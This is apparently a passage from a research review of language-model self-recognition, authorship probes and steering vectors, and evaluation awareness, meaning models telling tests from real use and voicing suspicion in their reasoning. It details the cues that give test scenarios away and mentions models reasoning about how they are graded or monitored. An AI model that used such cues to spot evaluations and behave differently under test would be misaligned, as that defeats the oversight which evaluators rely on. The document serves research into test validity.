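Across the 14 combinations that Barkhordar and Thapa tested, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the model's own solution was the longer one. Always choosing the longer solution would have scored 97.5% on GPT-5's pairs with Grok, well above GPT-5's own score. Most of the models seem to have treated the longer and better documented solution as their own. GPT-5 probably relied more on documentation than on length, since it chose the longer solution only about half the time when both had documentation.

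Barkhordar and Thapa then normalised the code by removing comments, function descriptions and type annotations, and giving local variables neutral names such as v0 and v1. The programs still passed the same tests, but most of the models' apparent skill disappeared. GPT-5's accuracy against Grok fell from 81.9% to 45.2%. They remeasured 12 results, some on self-recognition and some on identifying another model's code. Ten fell between 44% and 58% and were statistically indistinguishable from chance. The other two followed a difference in length that the normalisation had not removed.

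The tests could have missed small abilities, because the margins of error on those ten results extend up to 14 points from chance. The solutions also averaged only 7 to 20 lines, whereas a repository of several thousand lines would give a reader far more evidence of who wrote it. GPT-5 was the only flagship model among the five. But high scores on pairs of solutions can be misleading. An early version of one of Barkhordar and Thapa's prompts listed the two authors in the same order as their solutions, and most models scored between 86% and 99% from the order of the names alone.

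### Why the studies disagree

In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversation, safety questions and code. Within one experiment, they varied whether the models judged pairs or single texts, and whether those texts appeared inside a user's message or as the model's own earlier replies.

To separate recognition from judgements of quality, they used Elo ratings from Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models' answers is better. They fitted each model's accuracy as

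$$\text{accuracy} = \alpha + \beta\,(R_{\text{reader}} - R_{\text{author}})$$

where $R_{\text{reader}}$ is the rating of the model that judges the text and $R_{\text{author}}$ is the rating of the other model whose text it has to tell from its own. The slope $\beta$ measures how much a gap in quality matters, and $\alpha$ is the accuracy that remains when the two models have equal ratings.

For pairs in a user's message, the average $\alpha$ was about 0.60 and $\beta$ was 0.15 per 100 rating points. A typical model would therefore score 60% against an equal, 75% against a model rated 100 points lower and 45% against one rated 100 points higher. The last figure is below chance, as happened when GPT-3.5 claimed Opus's answers as its own. The models' choices also closely followed their opinions of which text was better. When St. Amand and colleagues asked for those opinions directly, the answers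 accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in recognition on pairs.

Quality doesn't fully explain the results, since $\alpha$ was above 0.5 for 21 of the 23 model configurations. But the rest of the effect may not be self-recognition, because models with the same rating can still write at different lengths. The experiment did not control for length, which explained much of Barkhordar and Thapa's results. When the analysis included only pairs of models within 20 rating points of each other, some models still scored above chance, but the samples were small and many of the pairs came from the same developer.

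The average $\alpha$ fell to 0.54 for single texts in a user's message, and to 0.52 for a single text that appeared as the model's own earlier reply. Individual models changed more. Gemini 2.5 Pro's $\alpha$ was 0.75 on pairs but 0.51 on single texts, so how well it seems to recognise its own writing depends heavily on the format. Claude Opus 4.1 held up best, with 0.72 on pairs and 0.62 on single texts.

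These differences explain most of the disagreement. GPT-4 scored 73.5% on pairs that set its own summaries against those of two weaker models and against human summaries, which all three models rated lowest. Davidson and colleagues used models of very unequal strength and got scores both above and below chance. Bai and colleagues used single texts and lists. Barkhordar and Thapa found 49% to 58% for single solutions, close to the average for single texts in the larger study.

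A self-written test reaches the model as a single text in a user's message or a file. In that format, models that haven't been trained to recognise their own writing have done only slightly better than chance. The quality heuristic may help to disguise some test inputs, since a complaint that a model wrote in deliberately clumsy English should look like somebody else's work. The heuristic also means that researchers can't solve the problem simply by having a weaker model write the test. St. Amand and colleagues point out that some safety measures insert a weaker model's text into a stronger model's context, and that the stronger model may detect the insertion from the difference in quality.

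### Self-preference

The model that writes test scenarios may also filter them by judging how realistic they are. Self-preference, a judge's bias towards its own output, could affect this step, because a judge that favours its own style would keep the scenarios in which that style is most recognisable.

Panickssery and colleagues found self-preference in all three of their models on pairs of summaries. Among the versions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 that they trained, self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition. On average, the models slightly preferred the summaries from before the training, which suggests that the rise wasn't a deserved preference for improved summaries. On one of the two collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled with their own name, even when the researchers had swapped the names.

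The correlation alone doesn't prove that recognition causes preference. St. Amand and colleagues came closer to showing this by training GPT-OSS 20B to identify texts by Qwen 3.0 30B as its own, then having it rank several models' answers to 805 instructions. Qwen's answers rose by 1.14 places on average. When they instead trained GPT-OSS to identify its own texts correctly, its own answers rose by 0.76 places. Llama 3.1 8B, however, ranked its own answers lower after five of seven training runs.

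Models' preference for their own answers may be much smaller in ordinary use than it looks, because a judge that wrongly votes for its own answer may just be bad at judging that question. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compared such votes with a control baseline over 37,448 pairs and found that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded it. The remaining self-preference was concentrated in certain tasks, including translation and following instructions.

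Barkhordar and Thapa found a clear case of self-preference in code. Claude Haiku preferred its own solutions to DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, while DeepSeek and Gemini preferred Haiku's solutions in the same pairs about 64% of the time. Haiku also favoured documented code when neither solution was its own, and its self-preference disappeared once the code was normalised. A judge like this would favour a well-documented test repository whether or not the judge had written it.

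### Easier comparisons and newer models

It should be easier for a model to tell its own text from a human's than from another model's. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 models on 15 abilities, including telling their own text from a human's. The model continues a short passage, and the benchmark pairs its continuation with the original human one, labelling them as the work of two entities. One version of the task asks which entity is the model. The other shows a new pair and asks which entity wrote each text. Guessing scores 50%, and three people in a pilot got everything right. Nearly all the models beat guessing across the benchmark's abilities. However, a model could solve the second version by matching styles, without knowing which entity it was.

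A model may also have to notice that someone has changed part of a text it wrote. Zhu, Bassman and colleagues tested this in *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text* (2025). They had one model write a story and another alter a passage, then asked the first model to find the alteration. Across 36,000 stories, six models did consistently better than chance. They did worse on longer stories and on changes near the beginning or the end, and some models' edits were much easier to find than others'. A model might find the altered passage by its contrast in style with the surrounding text, without recognising that text as its own. Test contexts that mix generated text with real files offer a similar contrast.

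Newer models are better than older ones at recognising machine-written text, but they are not consistently better at recognising their own text than other models' text. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 15 models each write 1,000 texts. The models then judged whether each of these texts, and each of 1,000 human ones, came from a person or a machine. Average accuracy was 52.0% for the oldest models, from 2023 and early 2024, and 93.7% for those from 2026. The 2026 models were 91.3% accurate when the machine-written texts were their own and 91.5% accurate when the texts came from other 2026 models.

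This average combines gains and losses. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro was 5.9 points more accurate with its own texts, and Claude Opus 4.7 was 0.9 points more accurate. GLM-5.1 was 5.8 points less accurate, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best detector overall, was 5.1 points less accurate. Yuan and colleagues did not ask the models whether they had written the texts themselves, so a model could have recognised its own work without becoming more accurate, because it would already have classified the text as machine-written. The result does show that authorship helps little in judging whether a supposedly human text came from a machine, which is the more important question for a test.

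*Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) is more favourable to self-recognition. Without special training, Claude identified which models wrote a set of political analyses with an F1 score of 70.4%, compared with 20% by chance and about 24% for Llama. The F1 score combines the share of each author's texts that a model finds with the share of its attributions that are correct. Claude found 79.1% of its own texts, 62.2% of GPT's and 43.6% of Mistral's. The paper presents this as evidence of self-recognition, but Claude may simply have a more distinctive style or name itself more often. To rule this out, another equally capable model would have to find Claude's texts less often than Claude does. Desai and colleagues found the opposite for the newer Opus 5.5.

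### What a low score can mean

A score near chance has at least three possible explanations: the text contains no signs of its author, the model can't use the signs that are there, or the model doesn't claim authorship even when it can use them. These explanations have different consequences for anyone who wants to test a model on inputs it wrote.

Some texts contain too little information to identify their author. After Barkhordar and Thapa normalised their code samples, more than a quarter of the pairs by Claude Haiku and DeepSeek were identical, so no reader could have told which model wrote which. Short scripts in a test may be just as hard to attribute, however capable the model becomes.

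More often, the solutions contain signs of which model wrote them, but the model doesn't use them. On the normalised pairs involving GPT-5, a simple trained classifier was still 93% to 96% accurate, while GPT-5 itself was at chance against Grok. A model may also notice a difference in style but attribute it to the wrong model. When GPT-5.3-Codex had to pick out Claude Opus 4.6's solution from pairs with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's, it was right only 7.8% of the time. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so it almost certainly could tell the two styles apart. It tended to attribute the documented solution to Claude. That would have worked for Claude Haiku, whose solutions nearly always had documentation, but only 7 of Opus's 257 solutions did.

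A low self-recognition score offers little reassurance, because training can raise it. Panickssery and colleagues did so using pairs of texts from only 500 articles. St. Amand and colleagues trained three models on a few hundred examples, and the skill generally carried over to other formats, though less reliably to code. They suggest that models might also acquire it by accident when developers train them on related tasks.

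GPT-5 never claimed a solution as its own, and when it declined to answer, it typically explained that it couldn't know whether it had written the code. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, its reasoning included the remark that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". That is a sensible policy for a model without memory, but it makes the yes-or-no answer useless as a measure of what the model can detect. Bai and colleagues also think developers may deliberately train commercial models not to recognise themselves. Researchers can get around a refusal by forcing a choice between two texts, or by checking whether "yes" becomes more probable on the model's own texts, even if the model never answers "yes".

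Recognition can affect what a model does in a test even if the model is never asked who wrote the input. Its internal activity may contain information about the author that doesn't show up in its answers. Ackerman and Panickssery found a direction in the activity of a small Llama model that researchers can use to change whether the model claims to have written a text. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) extends the question of recognition to the different characters that one model can play.

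## Internal signals that track authorship

Researchers can look inside a model for information about authorship that its answers don't show. Researchers outside the company that built the model can do this only if it is an open model, whose weights anyone can download.

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, that represents the token and what came before it. In Llama-3-8B, the list has 4,096 entries. A direction is a fixed pattern across these numbers, and a linear probe measures how strongly the activations follow one. If a probe can predict who wrote a text, the activations contain information about authorship, but the model might never use it. To test this, researchers change the activations along the direction and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

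### What a probe can read

Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, had four small open models write one- or two-sentence summaries of 8,192 BBC articles. They then gave each model its own summaries and the human-written ones, without the articles, and trained a linear probe on the average activations at one layer. The probes separated the two with an AUROC between 0.986 and almost 1. Removing capitals and punctuation and keeping only pairs of nearly equal length changed the accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

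The predictability of a summary to the model was a much less reliable signal of authorship. It identified the model's own summaries almost perfectly when the model could also see the article and the instructions. Without them, its AUROC was about 0.5 (chance) for the three Llama models and 0.32 for Ministral-3-8B, which found the human summaries more predictable than its own, perhaps because the human summaries were in its training data. The result without them is more relevant to test inputs, since a model that reads a customer's complaint doesn't see the request that produced it. Predictability to the model is also only one of the two terms in the log-likelihood ratio, and the other depends on how people write about the subject.

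The probes mostly detect that a machine wrote the text, rather than which model wrote it. The probe for Llama-3.1-8B separated that model's own summaries from human ones with 98.0% accuracy. It did slightly better on Ministral's summaries, at 98.7%, perhaps because they were longer. The probe for Ministral was more specific to its own model, with 99.9% accuracy on Ministral's summaries and 77% to 81% on those by Llama models.

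In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Llama-3-8B's activations as it read texts by many other models. Probes trained on one model's text reached average AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.99 on text from others, and came close to their best performance with only 10 to 100 examples. Probes trained on different datasets also had similar directions, and human texts scored higher the more heavily an AI had edited them. Llama-3-8B therefore represents something like "machine-written" even in text it did not write. But Quaremba and colleagues did not alter the activations, so their results don't show that the model uses this information.

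Ardoin and colleagues also planted a signal by adding one of two random vectors to a model's activations while it wrote. A classifier could then identify the vector from the text, with an F1 score of 99.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. This could serve as a watermark, but it isn't evidence that models recognise their own writing, because they ordinarily write without such a vector.

### A direction that controls claims of authorship

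In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) changed the activations of the chat version of Llama-3-8B. They first checked whether the model could recognise its own writing. Each of their four datasets held about 1,000 summaries, answers or continuations of existing texts, with versions by the model and by people, and in some cases by other models.

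When shown pairs of texts, the chat model was at first surprisingly good at picking out its own, even against texts by other models. But it was using length as a cue, because its texts were usually longer. After Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed all the texts to the same length, the model lost most of its success against other models but could still tell its own texts from human ones. Trimming improved its score on the one dataset where the human texts were longer than the model's.

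The base model failed at the same task. It also relied on length, but attributed the longer texts to someone else. Ackerman and Panickssery infer that the chat model learned in post-training how long its own answers tend to be. But the chat model may just favour longer texts, since most chat models in Barkhordar and Thapa's results on code favoured the longer solution even when another model had written it.

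Ackerman and Panickssery also showed the models one text at a time, together with the article or opening it was based on. They counted how often a model gave "yes, I wrote this" a higher probability for its own text than for the human one:

| Dataset | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| BBC summaries | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Wikipedia summaries and extracts | 52.3% | 49.5% |
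| Continuations of laws, Reddit posts and other texts | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The chat model beat chance on every dataset except the Wikipedia one. It made little use of predictability. Its own continuations were more predictable to it than the human ones in 99% of pairs, so it could have scored far above 65.8% by using predictability alone.

To find out what the model did use, Ackerman and Panickssery took 290 pairs in which it had judged both texts correctly. They subtracted its average activations for the human texts from its average activations for its own texts, then removed the parts of this difference that reflected only answer words such as "A", "yes" or "me".

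Adding the resulting vector at around layers 14 to 16 of the model's 32 made the model answer that it had written essentially every text, whoever the writer was. Subtracting the vector made it deny writing any of them. The model had originally attributed a news report about election lawsuits to a journalist, but with the vector added it answered, "I think that I wrote this!"

Adding a vector shows that it can control the answer, but not that the model normally relies on it, so Ackerman and Panickssery also removed it. The probability that the model claimed to have written a text fell from about 50% to under 30%, while its answers to unrelated questions stayed the same. This is causal evidence that the model uses the vector when asked about authorship.

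In another experiment, they added the vector only to the tokens of the text the model was judging, not to its answer. This also changed the model's verdict, and when the model was choosing between two texts, it could switch the choice. Removing the vector from the text had a much smaller effect, lowering the model's confidence in the correct answer in only 53% to 58% of trials, where 50% would mean no effect. The model must also be using other features of the text.

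The vector may represent "the kind of thing an assistant writes" more than authorship. The texts that activate it most are cheerful and conversational, and the texts at the other extreme are unpleasant or technically complex. Ackerman and Panickssery built the vector by contrasting the model's texts with human ones, and that contrast can't separate the two interpretations. An angry complaint or an error log might activate the vector only weakly, even if the model had written the text.

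In the base model too, the vector responds slightly more to self-written text, even when nobody has asked about authorship. But a stronger response goes with a higher probability of claiming to have written the text only in the chat model, and the correlation there is weak, at 0.11 on one dataset. The base model seems to have some of the relevant information without using it to answer.

### Texts written in character

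In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. reports much stronger self-recognition in Llama-3.1-70B. The chat model judged one-sentence summaries of news articles, about 30 from each source. On average, it gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 that it had written its own summaries, and near zero for human ones. It was about equally confident that it had written its base model's summaries, so the recognition is not specific to one version of the model.

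The model also classified famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence as not its own, although it has memorised them and can predict almost every next word. Predictability therefore can't be its only criterion. It could be comparing a text's probability under two assumptions, that the model wrote it and that someone else did. This could explain the result because a memorised text is predictable under both. But the model may simply have learned who wrote these texts.

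To study such comparisons, Asvin G. had the model write summaries as 22 different characters, including a librarian, a teenager, a pirate and a dragon. The model then judged the summaries as each of the 22 characters and as its usual assistant self. Each character's summaries scored highest when the same character judged them, and these scores averaged 0.78. As the assistant, the model gave the librarian's summaries 0.89 and the pirate's 0.05.

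Models also write test inputs in character, for instance as a customer or a colleague. The assistant almost never claimed texts written as a pirate as its own, but it tended to claim those written as some other characters, including a teenager and a professor. A plausible customer is probably more like the teenager or the professor than the pirate.

The assistant's claims followed a difference in entropy:

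$$\Delta H_p = H_{\text{Asst}}(\text{text}_p) - H_p(\text{text}_p)$$

Here $H$ is the model's average uncertainty about the next token while it reads a summary by character $p$, either as the assistant or as $p$. The assistant claimed the text less often when the entropy gap was larger (correlation −0.81). It also claimed the text less often when the activations for the character and for the assistant were farther apart (−0.88), and this distance tended to increase with the entropy gap (+0.66).

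For distinctive readers such as the pirate and the dragon, comparing the reader's entropy with the writer's no longer predicted the claims. The best predictor was how much lower the reader's entropy was than the assistant's on the same text. Asvin G. tried each of the 22 characters as the baseline in place of the assistant. For seven of the eight most distinctive readers, the assistant was among the three best baselines.

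Asvin G. suggests that the model carries out an implicit likelihood-ratio test. When someone asks the pirate persona whether it wrote a text, the model would compare how probable the text is for the pirate with how probable it is for the assistant. The evidence is correlational, and he did not test the mechanism directly. The idea explains least about the ordinary case, in which the model reads a test input as the assistant, because comparing the assistant with itself always gives zero. Using the base model for the comparison instead didn't work well either.

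*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* also includes a causal experiment on 20 of the model's own summaries and 20 human ones. Asvin G. shifted the activations in the earlier layers along a direction related to entropy. A strong shift one way made the model label nearly all the summaries as its own, and a strong shift the other way made it label almost none as its own. Most of this effect came from the tokens before the summary. Shifting only those tokens raised the probability that the model labelled a human summary as its own from 0.16 to 0.71. Shifting only the tokens in the summary never made the model label human text as its own, and a strong shift in either direction made it misclassify the summaries it had written. A model's answer about whether it wrote an email might therefore depend on the text before the email.

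### Reactions when nobody asks

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how certain models were about the next token, without asking them who wrote the text. Five chat models answered the same 20 questions, and each then read all five sets of answers. Every model had lower entropy, meaning it was more certain about the next token, on its own answers than on any other model's. This result can't be explained by one model writing text that all five models find easy to predict.

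The difference was largest when the text was in the assistant's turn. In Llama-3.1-70B it also appeared when the same text was in a user's message, where a self-written complaint would normally be. The base model showed no difference. Among chat models, the difference was essentially absent at about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion.

OLMo-3-32B is available at several stages of post-training, so G. and Lindsey could see when the effect emerged. After the model was trained on examples of good answers, the effect appeared only in the assistant's turn. Training on preferences between answers extended it to user messages and plain text, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers strengthened it further.

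"Recognition" may be too strong a word for this. A model's own text contains few tokens that surprise it, and even a base model grows more certain after unsurprising ones. G. and Lindsey measured how one added token changes the entropy of the next prediction:

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta$$

$S$ is the surprise of the added token, $H$ is the entropy before it, and $\Delta H$ is the change in entropy. The sensitivity $a$ was similar for the base model and the chat model. The constant $\beta$ was near zero on web text but strongly negative at the start of the assistant's turn, where the chat model became more certain even when a token was exactly as surprising as expected. Surprise therefore explains part of the effect, and something about the chat format explains another part. Neither explanation requires the model to represent that it wrote the text.

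Surprise plays a causal role, since shifting the activations along the directions that track it raised or lowered the model's output entropy. Shifting them along directions that track entropy itself changed the output entropy by only about 0.05 nats, although a probe could read those directions just as easily. G. and Lindsey's result clearly shows that a probe can find information that doesn't drive the behaviour it describes.

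Lindsey found in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) that models can also report that someone else put words into their turn, apparently by comparing the words with what they had intended to write. In Llama-3.1-70B, these reports depend on a different mechanism from the drop in entropy, so a model could react to its own text without being able to report that it wrote it.

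### Whose turn a text is in

In a conversation, a model has to keep track of who supplied each message, which is a separate question from whose style it resembles. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed the same 150 short descriptions in an assistant, user or system message. Only the assigned source differed, and the model did not need to have written the text. They compared the activations using

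$$R_A = \frac{D_{US}}{(D_{AU}+D_{AS})/2}$$

where $D_{US}$ is the distance between the user and system versions of a text, and $D_{AU}$ and $D_{AS}$ are the distances from the assistant version to each of them. A low $R_A$ means that the assistant version stands apart. Li and colleagues called this mark a self-index and found it in 13 of 25 open models. Seven of the 13 also recognised the assistant's messages as their own when asked, and none of the 12 models without the mark did. If the mark and the ability were unrelated, this pattern would arise with a probability of 0.4%.

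Li and colleagues then replaced each model's activations for its own message, along eight directions in each layer, with its activations for the same text in a user message. They did this in six models, testing one of them both with and without written reasoning. In every case, the rate at which the model claimed to have written its own message fell to 7% or less. The reverse edit made the models more likely to claim they had written a user's message, though only slightly in one of them.

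The same edits could also change a model's behaviour when it wasn't asked about authorship. In a guessing game, the writer of one message said they had chosen the secret number. The model should wait for a guess if it wrote that message and make a guess if the user did. Under one version of the instructions, removing the mark from gpt-oss-120b's own message made it stop acting as the player with the secret in all 100 games. In some other models, removing the mark had little or no effect.

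The mark may depend on small formatting details. When Qwen3.8-27B answers without written reasoning, its chat format adds an empty reasoning block to the assistant's messages. Without that block, the probability that the model claimed to have written its own message fell from 0.79 to 0.10.

A complaint written by the model but placed in a user message would be marked as the user's, even if it sounds like the model. That might hide its origin, but the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B still had lower entropy on its own text in user messages. A model can therefore treat a message as the user's and still react to its style.

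### From open models to the strongest ones

Ackerman and Panickssery, Asvin G., Li and colleagues, and G. and Lindsey all altered activations in open models. G. and Lindsey describe the models they used as well behind the strongest of the time. Only the developers of closed models could repeat the experiments on those models. G. and Lindsey's effect grew with model size, so it may be larger in stronger models. Ackerman and Panickssery also expect their findings to carry over to other models, and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised its own texts better than Llama-3-8B did.

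Other results make it risky to extrapolate from size or capability. The self-index was only somewhat more common in larger models and had no clear relation to scores on a difficult science benchmark. Qwen3.8-27B has it, but Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, which share its architecture, don't. Training details seem to matter a good deal, and developers of closed models disclose few of them. When St. Amand and colleagues tested recognition through models' answers, the results also varied with the task and where the text appeared.

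Most of these experiments used short texts in simple conversations. An agent's context mixes its own messages with files, tool outputs and retrieved documents, often switching between them every few lines, and G. and Lindsey don't know how the entropy signal behaves there. None of the experiments measured whether a model that detects its own writing then suspects it is being tested. Researchers study that question with separate probes for evaluation awareness.

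## Telling evaluations from real use

Evaluation awareness can mean the ability to tell tests from deployment, the tendency to consider the question unprompted, or the tendency to mention a suspected test. These don't always occur together. For example, a coding agent may notice that a language model wrote a customer's complaint but never wonder whether the customer exists. If it does wonder, it may mistake a real customer for a fake one, or suspect a test without mentioning it.

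Claude 3 Opus showed all of these in 2024, when it speculated during a retrieval task that someone had inserted a passage "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) quotes this remark as one of the first signs of evaluation awareness. Later studies usually measure one aspect at a time. Asking a model to classify transcripts measures whether it can tell tests from real use. Reading its written reasoning shows how often it both considers that it may be in a test and says so. Probes can find the distinction in its activations even if the model never mentions it.

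### Asking models to classify transcripts

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues made the first large measurement of how well models tell evaluations from real use. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which ones came from tests. The AUROC reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents, according to Li and colleagues. People did better overall, scoring about 0.92, which *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) cites as the human upper bound.

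EvalDetectBench updates this work with 746 transcripts. Of these, 413 come from tests, including programming tasks, exam questions, harmful requests and scenarios that invite a model to scheme. The other 333 come mostly from public chat logs and from coding sessions that users published. Agents working with tools account for 24% of the test transcripts but 44% of the real ones, so a judge could score about 0.60 just by calling every chat a test and every agent session real.

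The judge reads a transcript, then answers a question about where it came from. Li and colleagues wrote or adapted 20 such questions. Most ask directly whether the conversation was an evaluation, but three are indirect, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would harm anyone in the real world. An answer that points to a test counts as $v_k = 1$ and any other as 0, and the transcript's score is the average over $K$ questions:

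$$P(\text{eval}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k$$

Needham and colleagues chose five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and put them to every model. Li and colleagues chose questions for each judge separately, trying every combination of up to five on a fifth of the transcripts and keeping the one with the highest AUROC. This made no difference for three of the six judges, but for others it raised AUROC by as much as 0.08. A low score on questions chosen for another model may therefore reflect the questions more than the model being tested.

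Twelve judges scored between 0.76 and 0.89:

| Developer | AUROC, from oldest to newest model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 0.76; Sonnet 4.6: 0.88; Opus 4.6: 0.89 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 0.76; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 0.87 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 0.78; GPT-5.1: 0.80; GPT-5.4: 0.83 |
| Four developers of open models | 0.78 to 0.81 |

The newest model did best in each closed family. Some of Anthropic's gain probably comes from size, since Haiku is its line of small models. The most recent judges date from March 2026, and stronger models have appeared since, so these scores probably understate what current models can do.

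The tests closest to self-written ones were the hardest to recognise. Li and colleagues included sessions from Petri, an auditing tool in which an auditor model, here Claude Sonnet 4.6, builds a scenario around the target model being tested. Averaged over each judge's own questions, these sessions scored 0.62 with GPT-5.4, 0.91 with Opus 4.6 and 0.97 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus was no more likely than Gemini to judge scenarios by another Claude model to be tests. However, each judge read sessions in which it had been the target, so they did not all read the same text.

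Models can also differ on what counts as a test. One transcript contains a request for a spreadsheet that models a business's profits, with a note that someone will grade the final message. Opus and Gemini classified the task as a test because of the grading. GPT-5.4 classified it as practical because real work also gets reviewed. For tasks from the same benchmark, GPT-5.4 almost always labelled the purpose practical, but on another question it almost always answered that the task came from a test. Both answers are reasonable, since the benchmark uses realistic work to test models.

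The question itself may also make the judge more likely to rate a transcript as a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) points out that asking "Does this look like a test?" tells a model that somebody is testing it. AUROC partly corrects for this because it depends only on the ranking of the scores, which stays the same if the question raises every score equally. The ranking can change if the question mainly raises the scores of ambiguous real transcripts.

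Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit, reasoning that a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. This argument assumes that the model answers honestly. It is also less convincing for agents, because an agent can open more files and run commands during a test to check its surroundings, while a judge sees only a finished transcript.

### Who wrote the assistant's replies

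Real transcripts contain generated text too, since a model wrote the assistant's side. Li and colleagues tested whether the verdict depends on which model wrote it. They collected real coding sessions with six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then had each model judge about 50 sessions from each of the six, using two questions. Because every session was real, a perfect judge would have scored them all 0.

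Sessions with Claude Opus averaged 0.410, those with GPT models 0.527 and those with Gemini models 0.603. Every judge, whichever company had built it, found the sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 most like deployment. An analysis of variance then divided the differences between individual scores among their possible sources:

| Source of the differences | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Which model wrote the assistant's replies | 11.25% |
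| Which model judged the session | 27.08% |
| Particular combinations of writer and judge | 3.21% |
| Everything else, including the task | 58.47% |

Scores were slightly lower when the writer and judge belonged to the same family (0.498) than when they belonged to different families (0.521). They should have been higher if models treated their own writing in particular as a sign of a test. The small share for writer-judge combinations also means that any special reaction to a model's own text is small at most. The judges seem to respond to features that they all read in much the same way. Similarly, several models in Desai and colleagues' experiment recognised Anthropic's style at least as well as Claude Opus 5.5 did.

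This is evidence against the idea that models generally become suspicious when they read their own writing. But it covers only text in the assistant's replies, where a model's writing is expected, and not user messages such as a customer's complaint written in the model's own style. The comparison also groups models by family, so it doesn't separate a judge's own transcripts from those of other models in the same family.

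Different models may also attract users with different requests. To separate the requests from the writing, Li and colleagues kept only the first user message of each session and showed it to the judges twice, once with the original model's reply and once with a reply the judges had written. With the original replies, average scores for the six writers' sessions differed by up to 0.147, and Claude's sessions looked the most real. With the judges' replies, the range shrank to 0.096 and the requests from Claude's users looked the most like tests, so Claude's replies were apparently what had made its sessions look the most real.

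The judges' own replies also made the sessions look more real, lowering the average score from about 0.68 to 0.42. If a model treated its own text as a sign of a test, the score would probably have risen. But the judges wrote their replies without tools, so those replies may have differed from the originals in type as well as style.

The writer's influence is hard to remove. Li and colleagues had the judges rewrite up to the last nine messages of a session, and the original writer still accounted for 8.4% to 11.3% of the variance. Drawing real transcripts mostly from one developer's models can therefore change which judge seems most perceptive. Li and colleagues recommend using real transcripts from the judge's own model family where possible.

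### What models say in their reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers have another model search this text for remarks such as "this may be a test". The resulting rate of verbalised awareness leaves out cases in which a model considered the possibility but didn't write it down.

The rate can rise quickly during training. Li and colleagues report that it rose from 20% to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, citing the model's system card (the developer's account of how it tested the model). Anthropic says in its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 that verbalised awareness is significantly higher than in earlier models, but has had only modest effects on behaviour so far.

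OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives rates for several settings. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, ran Astra through six environments built to tempt it into deception or sabotage. OpenAI simulated Astra's deployment on 54,218 internal coding tasks. Each simulation kept the earlier conversation and had Astra produce a new final turn, while another model supplied the output of Astra's tools. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a separate OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models reasoned in a test of whether they respect warnings and in comparable real coding sessions.

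| Setting | Model | Voiced awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's environments, "max" reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| Apollo's environments, "xhigh" effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's environments, "xhigh" effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Simulated coding deployment | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Simulated coding deployment | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| The original coding traffic | Several models | 0.76% |
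| Test of respecting warnings | Six models | 57.0% to 83.7% |
| Comparable real coding sessions | The same six | 4.6% to 23.5% |

Astra voiced awareness much less often in the simulation than in Apollo's environments, presumably because most of each simulated context was real. The comparison with the original traffic is harder to interpret because several models produced that traffic. Part of the gap between 0.76% and 9.6% may therefore come from Astra's habits, which would also appear in its real use.

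The rate also depends on what counts as awareness. OpenAI tracks a broader category called metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. A model can do this without believing that the situation is fake. OpenAI found almost identical rates of metagaming in the simulation and in the original production traffic, although remarks about being in an evaluation were far more common in the simulation.

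A test can also become easier to recognise as models improve. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) says that stronger models are quicker to notice inconsistent tool output, synthetic data and contrived obstacles. Infobae reports that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

### False alarms on real work

A model that says "this is a test" in most tests may also say so in real use, so the test rate means little without a deployment rate to compare it with. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that on every safety test except the one for jailbreaks, a model called Beam voiced awareness of being tested about as often as it normally does on deployment prompts. Someone who saw only the test rates could have mistaken this general habit for an ability to recognise tests.

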